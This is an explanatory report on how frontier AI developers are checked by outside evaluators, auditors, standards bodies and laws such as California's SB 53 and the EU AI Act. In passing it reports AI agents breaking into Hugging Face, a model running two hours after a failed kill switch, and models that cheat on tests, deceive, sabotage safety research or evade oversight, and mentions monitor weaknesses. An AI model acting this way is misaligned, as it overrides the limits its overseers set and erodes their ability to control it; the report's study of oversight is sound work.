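Amodei wanted embedded evaluators to verify that companies keep their commitments, but as Zvi points out, none of the four OpenAI assessments does this. This is the most important omission in the evaluators' tasks. Apollo may learn whether models try to subvert their safeguards, and Transluce may learn whether the alignment tests are any good, but nobody is assigned to check whether OpenAI followed its *Preparedness Framework* when it released Astra. METR's remit at Anthropic does include the company's practices.

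OpenAI says the agreements also support its commitments under the White House accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. That claim is plausible because the accord's terms are much less demanding than what Altman asked for.

### What redactions can hide

The details that a company can reasonably withhold from a public report may also be the evidence for a serious finding. Readers can take this into account only if evaluators can tell them that something is missing.

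Suppose evaluators carry out 100 reviews, and 20 find a serious problem. The company removes the problem from ten of those reports, citing confidentiality. If the evaluators can't mention the removals, readers see 90 reports that appear clean, and ten of them (11%) hide a serious problem. Now suppose that every redaction carries a notice, and that 20 of the 80 harmless reports also contain one, to protect trade secrets. Of those 90 reports, readers then know that the 60 without a notice are clean. They can ask about the other 30, a third of which hide a serious problem.

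In a pilot at OpenAI that ended in August 2026, METR and Redwood Research had the weaker arrangement. Each sent one researcher, who worked under escort on devices that never left the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report and the public got a broad summary, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the evaluators could not independently disclose that it had done so. The two researchers still found several new weaknesses in the system that monitors OpenAI's agents. OpenAI said it had fixed those affecting its live safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes.

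The later agreements have better terms on redactions. METR can publicly dispute Anthropic's redactions without revealing the redacted contents. Apollo can explain how OpenAI's redactions affect its conclusions, and OpenAI may not ask for a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable.

Under its rule about conversations, Apollo can publish what an engineer tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it in some other way. If an engineer mentions that monitoring was switched off for a week and OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal. That would alert careful readers, but they might never learn what the engineer said.

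### What evaluators need from developers

Money is the most obvious way for a company to influence an evaluator. Anthropic is funding Accenture's work directly, though it says the money should eventually come from "pooled or government sources", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. Another part of Accenture promotes Anthropic's products to businesses, which gives the firm a second reason to please Anthropic.

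On the day Anthropic announced the partnership, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter setting out minimum conditions for evaluators' independence. They wrote that frontier AI companies should not own or govern an evaluator, should not have other significant business with it, and should not make any reward depend on its findings. Accenture appears to fail the second condition, unless its other business with Anthropic is too small to count as significant. The letter doesn't rule out direct payment, so an evaluator could meet all three conditions and still depend on its client for most of its income.

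METR avoids this problem by taking no payment from AI companies. It is funded by donations, and in August it announced that it had raised $71 million in six months, according to El Destape's *Revelan quiénes integran METR*. It funds its own work at Anthropic. But METR acknowledges in *Featured Research* that companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access to models and free use of them. METR has disclosed that this gives it an incentive to keep relations "cordial". Its offices are in a research centre that also hosts some AI company staff, and some of its people have close personal relationships with company employees. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, has questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff.

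These disclosures count in METR's favour, but they don't remove its dependence on developers. An evaluator without access to unreleased models has little to evaluate, and a developer can withhold access without giving a reason. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power". Even an honest evaluator may accept a narrower question, or choose the milder of two fair descriptions, because it hopes to get access again next year.

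Strict rules about personal ties would also exclude many of the people who can do the work. NPR quotes an estimate of a few dozen evaluation organisations worldwide, and the safety consultant Robin Bloomfield points out that experts will probably have encountered people from the companies during their careers. Changing who assigns evaluators to developers would be more practical than looking for experts with no personal ties to AI companies.

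### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on how to change auditors' incentives comes from audits of factory pollution in India. In Gujarat, certain industrial plants had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. The plants chose and paid the auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with 473 of these plants, in which 233 were randomly assigned to a different auditing system and the rest stayed under the old rules.

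Under the new rules, the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random and paid them a fixed fee from a common pool. Independent technicians repeated the measurements at a random selection of the plants. In the second year, auditors also earned more for accurate readings.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit on airborne particles, when 59% really did. They therefore passed at least 88% of the offenders (52 out of every 59). Many of their readings fell just below the limit. Auditors under the new rules were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant was within the limits. The plants then cut their pollution by a modest average of about 0.21 standard deviations, and much of that reduction came from the worst polluters.

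Random assignment would be easy to copy in AI. If three out of ten qualified evaluators are lenient, a developer that chooses its own can get a lenient one every time, compared with 30% of the time under random assignment. The small number of evaluators makes this harder, because a biology test needs biologists, but even a random draw between three suitable teams would stop a developer from always getting its favourite.

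A common pool of money would also be simple, and Anthropic has said it favours pooled funding in the long run. Pooling would do less for an evaluator like METR, which depends on developers for access rather than fees. For such evaluators, the equivalent reform would be to have someone other than the developer decide who gets access, and to make it hard for a developer to withdraw access after a bad report.

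The third change, rechecking, is much harder to transfer to AI. In Gujarat, a second technician could measure the same chimney with an agreed method and compare the result with a legal limit. There is no agreed way to measure how dangerous an AI model is. For example, estimates of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon by METR differed more than twentyfold depending on how METR counted cheating. If two competent evaluators disagreed by that much, the difference wouldn't show that either was biased, and nobody could fairly pay them based on accuracy.

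A second team could still rerun the first team's test on the same version of the model to check whether the score was reported honestly. It could also check whether a filter blocks the share of attacks that the company claims. This would catch false reporting, which was the main problem in Gujarat, but it wouldn't show whether a test measures the right danger. In AI, poor tests run by honest evaluators may well be more common than false reporting.

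The experiment tested the changes together, so it can't show how much the first two would achieve without the third. If the auditors became honest mainly because they feared a second visit, random assignment and pooled pay would do much less in AI. A regulator could also punish the plants for high readings, whereas an AI developer that receives a bad report under a voluntary pledge risks only its reputation. The trial is therefore strong evidence against letting developers choose and pay their own auditors, but weaker evidence that changing this would make models safer.

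### Levels of assurance

Outside checks vary so much that the word "audited" alone means little. One proposal for frontier AI auditing would grade them by AI Assurance Level, from AAL-1, for audits of a system over a limited period, to AAL-4, for continuous verification that would hold up even if the company tried to deceive the auditor. The proposal defines an audit as rigorous verification of a developer's safety and security claims, based on deep, secure access to non-public information. Auditors would examine the company's systems and practices as well as its models.

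By that definition, a few days of tests through a restricted connection would hardly count as an audit. METR's work at Anthropic comes closer, because six people with broad access can compare what the company claims with what it does. But it probably does not reach the top of the scale, since Anthropic controls the systems these evaluators use and withholds the model's architecture. OpenAI's pilot with METR and Redwood relied even more on the company's good faith, because the evaluators were escorted and limited to three weeks.

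Other researchers have suggested defining several levels of access to a model. At the highest level, evaluators would see the model's internal workings and receive comprehensive information about it. The researchers recommend this level for models much more capable than earlier ones, and for cases where the release decision depends on the evaluation.

METR made its own proposal the day before Anthropic announced METR's access. It asked developers to permit private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. It also said evaluators of unreleased models should ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to an employee's. METR's terms at Anthropic meet much of this, which is a good sign that developers can agree to it.

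None of these proposals will have much effect if a company can ignore the result. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". She wants a requirement that companies fix deficiencies and a way to notify affected outsiders when a model fails a safety check.

A developer could do part of this by itself, by promising to give evaluators the 20 business days that AEF-1 recommends and not to release the model until they had published their findings. For Astra, SecureBio would have needed 16 more business days, or just over three weeks, which is not much longer than the training pause OpenAI had taken in August. OpenAI could still have released the model after a bad report, but its customers could have read the report first.

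## Industry standards bodies and national law

A developer that chooses to wait for an evaluator's report can stop doing so at any time. Outsiders can depend on a check only if someone other than the developer holds at least one of the four roles: writing the standard, testing the model, judging the result or reporting compliance. In the second half of 2026, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic planned a standards body that would do some of this work for the whole industry. California, Illinois and the European Union used law instead.

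### FINRA and the Hassabis proposal

In July 2026, Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis proposed a US standards body to test the most capable models before release. His proposal, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, modeled the body on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which polices American brokers.

FINRA is a private non-profit funded by its members' fees. It makes and enforces rules, monitors daily trading for manipulation, licenses brokers and resolves disputes, as Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026) explains. A firm that trades securities with the public must normally join, so it loses that business if FINRA expels it. FINRA can also fine or suspend members. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, supervises FINRA and approves most of its rules before they take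 effect. A firm that thinks FINRA has punished it unfairly can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court.

Under Hassabis's plan, the new body would choose a set of benchmarks and the scores that make a model "Frontier-class". Under the Seoul commitments, each company decides this for its own models. At first, developers would voluntarily share frontier models with the body up to 30 days before release, and it would test them for signs of deception and for dangerous skills in areas such as hacking and biology. Federal agencies and the national laboratories would help where national security was at stake. Once the tests were shown to work, a frontier model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States.

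Only that last step takes the final judgement away from the developer. Until then, a company could hand over its model, receive a bad report and release the model anyway. Hassabis expects the change to follow "quickly" once the tests are "effective and robust", but he doesn't say who would decide when they are. Researchers still disagree about how to measure dangerous abilities, so a company that opposed the change could argue for years that the tests weren't ready.

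A company could also refuse to take part in the voluntary stage. In September 2026, Anthropic decided not to give Claude Mythos 5.1 to the UK's AI Security Institute for testing before release, a first for a major model, according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026). The time limit of "up to" 30 days is also only a maximum, so a company that shared its model a week before release would be within it. The full 30 days contain about 21 working days, just over the 20 that the AEF-1 standard recommends for an independent evaluation.

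Models that score below the benchmark thresholds would be exempt, which would protect start-ups and universities. The exemption could also cover a model trained only on biology, which might do badly on general benchmarks and still help someone make a weapon. The body could prevent this by including benchmarks for particular dangers. It would write its first tests in consultation with the developers and later build secret ones, so that nobody could train a model to pass them.

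Dario Amodei of Anthropic preferred an agency modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) instead. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that he wanted a federal agency able to block releases from its first day. The FAA is the closer match in one respect, because it decides whether a product is safe to use, while FINRA mostly supervises how firms behave. But the 737 MAX shows that an agency with the power to refuse approval may still approve a design it doesn't fully understand.

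### Advice on the design

The Trump administration was soon considering a similar plan for an independent regulator to vet AI models with industry input, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). The SEC, which seems an odd choice to oversee tests for biological weapons, would have supervised the regulator. Fortune (2026) explains that the SEC is the only federal agency with explicit legal authority to delegate powers to self-regulators. Any other supervisor might have needed a new law from Congress.

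Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, three former government and policy specialists, then offered advice in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, published through the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. They thought that a FINRA-style body could work but that its success would depend on details the proposals had left open.

Money worried them most. They compared an industry-funded evaluator to the credit-rating agencies, whose fees came from the companies whose debt they rated, an arrangement that undermined public trust in the 2008 financial crisis. FINRA tries to limit industry influence by giving public governors a majority on its board, but the public governors can acquire conflicts of interest of their own. Nguyen and colleagues therefore want to split the work into three parts:

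- Neutral bodies would write the definitions of "safe" and "tested", without any money from AI companies.
- AI companies would pay for shared testing equipment and software.
- Institutions with a record of serving the public interest would evaluate the models. They suggest pairing one with national security expertise, such as RAND, with one that knows civil rights, such as the Center for Democracy & Technology.

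Hassabis expects most of the money to come from industry, because experts and large-scale tests are expensive. Industry could provide most of the funding without companies paying for the writing of their own rules, because writing a standard costs much less than administering it. If a body spent $200 million a year, including $20 million on writing standards, public or charitable money would need to cover only that tenth of the budget.

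Nguyen and colleagues propose that each company promise several years of funding and model access in a single agreement, including access to models it uses only internally. The company could not then quietly withdraw the funding or access after a bad report, as it can today with the evaluators it invites.

They also point out that FINRA inspections have never produced a national security secret, while a body that tested every leading developer's unreleased models would produce many that foreign spies would want. They propose agreeing in advance on three levels of disclosure: public ratings, findings for the developer alone, and classified details. A small group with security clearance would pass on intelligence about threats to improve the tests, but the government would not write the tests.

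One recommendation is to certify a company's processes and continuous monitoring instead of a particular model's results on a particular day. This avoids giving a lasting certificate to a product that may be different next month. But a company can follow a certified process and still produce a dangerous model, so certifying processes could usefully supplement a decision about whether each model should go on sale, but can't replace it.

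### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* relays reporting by The Information that the White House had drafted an executive order, but the plan stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly opposed new AI regulation. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to reach agreement within the industry first.

On 15 September, OpenAI confirmed that it, Anthropic and Google were working on a standards body based on Hassabis's idea, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies intended to go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the body, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, by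 the end of the year or early in 2027. The details come from unnamed people familiar with the plan, and Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog* notes that the companies did not immediately respond to requests for comment.

The Authority would support outside organisations that test models before release, write guidelines for reporting incidents and set qualifications for auditors. It would also define how the companies' voluntary commitments should work in practice. If done well, this could fill a gap in the Seoul commitments, which leave each company to interpret phrases like "as appropriate" for itself. The working group was still debating whether the Authority should test models too. Some members thought the government's testing centre, CAISI, lacked the resources to test them thoroughly.

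The plan has few of the features that make FINRA effective.

| Feature | FINRA | Hassabis's proposal | Standards Authority, as reported in September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership | Compulsory for most firms that deal with the public | Voluntary review at first; later, a compulsory test for the US market | Undecided |
| Penalties | Fines, suspension and expulsion | Later, exclusion from the US market | Not announced |
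| Government supervision | The SEC | Federal oversight | None |
| Board | Public governors outnumber industry ones | Includes independent experts and open-source representatives | Not announced |

Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, also found no account of the Authority's enforcement powers. Without compulsory membership, those powers might not matter much. Suppose the Authority tells a member to delay a model by a month, which would cost the company $300 million. If membership is worth $100 million to it in customers' trust and good relations with officials, the company will do better by leaving. A broker that leaves FINRA gives up most of its business, so FINRA can enforce far more expensive decisions.

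Membership also determines who writes the rules. 李 reports that the first round of assessments would probably not include Meta or many developers of open models, though the Authority's standards might apply to them later. Aidan Gomez, Cohere's head, had already accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepted that AI needs guardrails, and wrote in a blog post that "the dispute is over who writes them". The objection is fair, because a test that costs $10 million to prepare for would be a small expense for Google but might keep a smaller competitor out of the market. Cohere is not an ideal critic, however, since its own framework got the lowest score in SaferAI's study.

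Competitors could also test each other's models directly. OpenAI and Anthropic were negotiating a legally binding agreement to do this, according to Fladgate. Each has the skill to test the other's models and a commercial reason to look hard for faults. But the proposed agreement covers only models already on sale, so it would not help a developer decide whether to release a new model.

Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework*, concludes from the history of finance that self-regulators can play a narrow role but cannot replace public oversight. FINRA's example supports this conclusion, because much of its power comes from the law and from the SEC, which oversees it.

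### Antitrust law

Competitors that agree on common rules may break antitrust law, which forbids companies from colluding to restrict competition. Amodei asked for a narrow exemption so that leading developers could coordinate on safety. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), was "deeply suspicious" of companies that sought both new regulation and an exemption. "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging," he said, according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* describes him as doubting the companies' sincerity.

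His suspicion is reasonable, since rules that are expensive to follow favour large companies. But the companies may still be sincere, because a rule can protect both the public and the firms that proposed it.

Other officials thought the companies didn't need an exemption. Jonathan Kanter, who used to run the Justice Department's antitrust division, said the law doesn't prohibit legitimate work on safety and security. Stanley Woodward, who now runs it, offered to meet any developer with a concern. He also cited a 2014 policy statement in which the two antitrust agencies said companies could usually share technical information about cyber threats.

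How far this helps depends on what the companies want to agree on. Sharing a new jailbreak, or a test for dangerous biological knowledge, closely resembles the sharing that the 2014 statement allows. An agreement to slow development or delay a release is much riskier because it restricts what competitors sell. Mondaq notes that the statement may not settle such cases. Hassabis suggested that his standards body might coordinate such a slowdown if the danger were serious enough.

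Government supervision could change how antitrust law applies here. In *Gordon v. New York Stock Exchange* (1975), the US Supreme Court allowed brokers to fix their commission rates, normally a clear antitrust offence, because Congress had given the SEC power over those rates. In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the court held the exchange liable for having its members cut off two outside dealers without a hearing, a decision the SEC had no power to review. A supervised AI body might therefore be able to do things that the planned Authority could not, though Congress would probably first have to pass a law giving the supervisor power over AI companies.

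The companies had apparently not launched the Authority by early December 2026, but they were still within their own timetable. On 30 November, the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI again called for tighter rules (Grande, 2026). Three days later, the signatories of the White House accord agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. They will probably have to choose those auditors before the Authority can set auditor qualifications.

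### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, makes some of companies' voluntary commitments legally enforceable. Large developers must publish a safety framework, follow it and avoid misleading statements about whether they have done so. They must also report critical safety incidents to a state office, and the law protects employees who raise concerns. According to the California Legislature's summary of the bill, the state attorney general can seek civil penalties.

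The law sets a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation. In the earlier example, a release was worth $2 billion to the company. Five violations at the maximum would cost it $5 million, or 0.25% of the release's value. A public finding that a company broke the law might do more damage than the fine, especially to a company that sells to governments and banks.

Unlike the Seoul commitments, SB 53 gives an official the power to act when a company breaks its commitments. But the company still writes the framework, tests the model and decides whether to release it. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, which tracks compliance with the Seoul commitments, said the law requires companies to "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it.

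SB 53 can reward companies for promising less, because a company that promises outside tests of its safeguards and then skips them risks a penalty, while one that never promised them does not. The law may encourage more revisions like xAI's, which replaced "would" with "may". It works best when a company has already written a clear and demanding framework.

### GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public dispute over SB 53 began about a month after the law took effect. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, on 5 February 2026. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes it as the first model the company treated as High in cybersecurity. It was also the first to pass the thresholds on all three of OpenAI's hacking tests. OpenAI was not certain that the model had reached the High level but couldn't rule it out, so it was "activating the associated safeguards".

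OpenAI's framework required special protections for models with High cyber risk, to prevent them from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reports the Midas Project's claim that OpenAI did not appear to have put these protections in place before release.

OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. It said the extra protections were necessary only when High cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. The company believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the system card.

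Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, answered that the wording "doesn't look ambiguous to me". The Midas Project added that OpenAI should have clarified any ambiguity before the release. It also disputed the factual claim, because an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

OpenAI's interpretation makes technical sense. A model that can't work alone for long has less opportunity to sabotage anything, so strong protections against sabotage might be unnecessary. But SB 53 binds a company to its published framework, and an unwritten rule isn't part of that framework, even if it's sensible. OpenAI also explained its interpretation in the document that announced the release, so nobody outside the company could object beforehand.

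Even on its own interpretation, OpenAI used a different standard of proof for each condition. It treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it couldn't rule out the danger. For autonomy, it relied on the model's failure to show the ability in substitute tests, supported by its own experts' judgement, though it admitted having no definitive way to measure autonomy. If it had applied the cybersecurity standard to long-range autonomy, it might have had to add the protections.

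None of this proves that OpenAI broke the law. Whether it did depends on the framework's exact wording and on what protections were actually in place, which the public can't establish but a court could. The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation, and apparently no public ruling has followed.

The same safeguard came up again in July, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Some experts questioned whether the company had properly protected itself against misaligned models in large-scale internal use, according to Fortune (2026). The break-in fell outside SB 53's disclosure and enforcement rules, according to Politico reporting cited in The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, and OpenAI disclosed it voluntarily. The company has since asked California to strengthen the law.

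The Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* treats GPT-5.3-Codex as part of a wider pattern of commitments that "seem to give way" when they conflict with releasing a model. A watchdog looking for violations will find more of them than cases of quiet compliance. Its list therefore can't establish how often companies keep their commitments, though it does show that a binding commitment needs to be interpreted by someone other than the company that made it.

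The FTC may also test whether it can hold companies to their public promises. It has opened an investigation into possible unfair or deceptive practices at several leading AI companies, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). As under SB 53, a deception case would compare what a company said with what it did, but it would not decide whether the company's safety standard was good enough.

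### Independent auditors in California and Illinois

California has since passed two laws about outside assessors. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent organisations to assess the safety and risks of AI models. AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity, as Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports. The register addresses one of the main complaints about the White House accord, that it doesn't define who is qualified to audit a developer. The register could conflict with the planned Standards Authority, which would set its own qualifications.

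A company could still pick the most lenient auditor on the register. The value of SB 813 will depend on whose standard the assessors apply and whether developers have to use them.

An Illinois law, SB 315, will require developers to have an independent audit of their compliance every year from 2028, according to Tam's survey of the emerging rules, *United States*. An auditor who visits every year can notice that a company has gradually stopped following a procedure, which someone who tests a single model might miss.

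But a yearly audit will usually come too late to influence a release. If a company releases its models evenly throughout the year, they will have been on sale for six months on average by the next audit. The auditors' task under the law is to check compliance, and a company can comply fully with weak rules. If developers choose and pay the auditors, Illinois will have copied the arrangement that produced so many false reports in Gujarat.

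In September, Governor Gavin Newsom of California asked a group of experts for ways to strengthen the state's AI laws, and on 18 November he released their recommendations. Under their proposals, the state would set minimum standards for all AI companies, and independent testers would check models during training, development and deployment. The state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, and could limit the use of AI to design its own successors.

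Together, these powers would leave very little of the four roles entirely to developers. But they are only recommendations, and a shutdown order would work only if the company could carry it out. Fladgate reports that an automated kill switch failed during an incident on 20 September, and that the model ran for more than two hours before engineers stopped it by hand. The recommendations sensibly call for companies to have verified plans for containing and shutting down their models.

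Congress has considered bills on independent audits and testing before deployment, but Tam reports that none has become law. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act gives public officials more power over developers than any of the American laws. It applies to general-purpose models on the European market, wherever the developer is based. The strictest duties cover models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10^25 calculations. The developer must test such a model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft.

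The Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025, explains how to meet these duties. Signing it is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show that it complies in some other way. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

The Code sets some of the standards that developers would otherwise set for themselves. Every signatory to the safety chapter must consider four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* does not track manipulation, so the Code can require the company to assess a danger that its own rules leave out.

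Under the Code, the company defines its own measurable risk tiers for each danger. It must explain which risks it considers acceptable, leave a safety margin, and go ahead only if the model's risks are acceptable. The Code prescribes the form of a threshold, but the company decides where to set it. One company could set its limit at a model that helps novices with a single step in making a weapon, and another at a model that guides them through the whole process.

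Signatories must also have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate their models, with two exceptions. A company doesn't need outside evaluators if the new model is about as safe as, or safer than, one that has already been through the full process. It also doesn't need them if it searched early enough, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and couldn't find any. In that case, it must account for the extra uncertainty in its assessment.

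This is much stronger than the Seoul commitments, which don't require any outside evaluation. But the company chooses the evaluators, and the exceptions give it some room to avoid using them. Because evaluators are scarce, a company that offers short deadlines and poor access might honestly report that nobody suitable applied.

Before putting a model on the market, a signatory normally gives the EU's AI Office a report with its test results and its reasons for accepting the remaining risk. The office can therefore examine reasoning that the public may never see. However, the developer doesn't need the office's approval, so it still makes the first decision to release the model.

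Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to overrule that decision. It can demand documents and evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, who may get access to the source code. If it finds a serious risk, it can require the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million, hundreds of times California's maximum for a single violation. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models already on the market before August 2025 into compliance.

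These powers are most useful against a model that a company runs on its own servers, because the company can switch it off. A recall can't retrieve the weights of a model that thousands of people have downloaded. The Commission also has to compete with developers to recruit people who can tell whether a developer's tests are any good.

A dash in the table below marks a role that stays with the developer, as far as the published terms show. SB 53 holds companies only to rules they wrote themselves, while EU law lets officials shape those rules and overturn a company's judgement.

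| Arrangement | Writing the standard | Testing | Judging the result | Reporting compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments | – | – | – | – |
| Standards Authority (planned) | The Authority | Outside testers, perhaps also the Authority | – | Auditors who meet its qualifications |
| Hassabis's proposal, final stage | Standards body | Standards body, with federal agencies | Standards body | Not specified |
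| California SB 53 | – | – | – | Attorney general and courts can check the company's claims |
| California SB 813 | Depends on the assessor's terms | Independent organisations can assess models | – | – |
| California AB 1405 | – | – | – | Registered auditors |
| Illinois SB 315 | – | – | – | Independent auditors, yearly from 2028 |
| California recommendations (not law) | The state sets a minimum | Independent testers | The state can order a shutdown in an emergency | Independent verifiers |
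| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | The Code sets the dangers and the form of thresholds; the company sets the limits | The company and, with exceptions, outsiders; the Commission can also test | The company first; the Commission can overrule it | The company reports to the AI Office; the Commission can investigate |

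## Certification by a multinational body

The European Commission can order a developer to withdraw a model from the European market, but the developer can keep selling it elsewhere. A body that answered to many governments could apply one judgement in all their markets. No such body existed in late 2026, but governments had promised common thresholds and built a network of testing institutes, and researchers had designed several kinds of certifier.

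### The thresholds that ministers promised

At the AI Seoul Summit on 22 May 2024, the day after the companies' pledge, ministers from 27 countries and a representative of the European Union issued the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity*. They planned to work with companies, researchers and civil society to identify the thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe without safeguards. They hoped to have proposals ready for the Paris summit, less than nine months later.

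The ministers named two dangerous abilities a model could have. It could give terrorists and other non-state groups meaningful help in making or using chemical or biological weapons, or it could evade human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. The ministers did not name cyberattacks, the danger for which OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra its highest risk rating two years later.

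The UK government made the agreement sound firmer than it was by announcing that countries would develop "shared risk thresholds". The ministers had agreed only to identify thresholds and draft proposals, not to adopt any. Michelle Donelan, then Britain's technology secretary, said companies would set the thresholds beyond which they wouldn't release a model, while countries would "set thresholds where risks become severe". Companies would therefore still have decided whether to release their models even if the ministers had settled on shared thresholds. A common definition of "severe" would still have helped, because a company with a looser limit would have had to explain the difference.

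The Paris summit of February 2025 produced no such thresholds. France had widened the agenda to subjects such as jobs, energy use and access to AI, and the United States and Britain declined to sign the final statement. The New Delhi summit a year later produced no common thresholds either. In November 2026, a group of governments, developers and researchers promised to create a common framework for assessing and managing the risks of advanced models, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026). The ministers in Seoul had hoped to have similar work well under way by February 2025.

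### A network that tests but does not certify

At the 2024 AI Seoul Summit, leaders of ten countries and the EU backed joint work on the science of AI safety in the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science*. Ministers at the summit added that their AI safety institutes would share test data and good practice, "as appropriate", and write testing guidelines together. In November 2024, the institutes formed a network, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. China is not a member.

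In the network's first joint exercise, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model whose weights anyone could download. They measured its general knowledge, its tendency to make things up and its performance in several languages. Later exercises covered more languages and examined how AI agents behave, including whether they leak sensitive information and how well they can hack.

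The aim was to find out whether different institutes can measure the same thing in the same way, as any international limit would require. Suppose a treaty banned models that score above 50% on a test. If a model scored 46% with one institute's set-up and 54% with another's, it would be legal in one country and banned in the other, though neither institute had made a mistake.

The network can't certify models, because its members have not agreed on a requirement that models must meet. They also have no common legal power to obtain a model or block its release. The American and British institutes have gone furthest, by jointly testing a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in October 2024. They published their results four weeks after the release and did not say whether Anthropic should have released the model.

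### Certifying countries instead of models

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) contains one of the most detailed plans for a multinational certifier. It proposes an International AI Organization (IAIO) that would certify countries and would not test models. Most of the paper's twelve authors worked at universities and research institutes, and two worked at Microsoft, which later signed the Seoul commitments.

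The IAIO and national regulators would write minimum standards for AI companies, data centres and the regulators. A country would earn a certificate by putting those standards into law and showing it could enforce them. In the version the researchers describe in detail, the country's own regulator would then license AI companies. The scheme leaves out AI that governments build for their armed forces and intelligence services, because the researchers expected agreement on military AI to come more slowly.

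Certified countries would enforce the system through trade. They would refuse to import AI products from uncertified countries, or goods whose supply chains include such AI, and could also refuse to export advanced chips to them. Each government might be tempted to let others bear the cost of these bans, so Trager and colleagues suggest that, after some time to prepare, countries should have to write the bans into their own law to get a certificate. Enforcement, which normally requires governments to act together, would then happen unless they acted together to avoid it.

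In a hypothetical case, the IAIO's standard is that a model with its safeguards on must not give novices serious help in making a biological weapon. Country A has adopted the standard, and the IAIO's auditors have certified the country after reading its law and examining its regulator's past decisions.

A company in Country A applies for a licence to release its new model. The regulator tests the model, finds that simple tricks get past its safeguards, and refuses. The company improves its filter, the regulator repeats the tests, and the model passes. Country B has nobody who can test such a model, so it relies on Country A's certificate and allows the release. Officials in Country B never see the model's weights or the test results.

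In a worse case, the government of Country A wants the export revenue and pushes its regulator to license the model despite the failed test. The IAIO cannot cancel the licence, but its auditors might discover the decision a year later and withdraw Country A's certificate. Country B and the other members would then have to shut out the model, along with the products of every other AI company in Country A, including those that had followed the rules.

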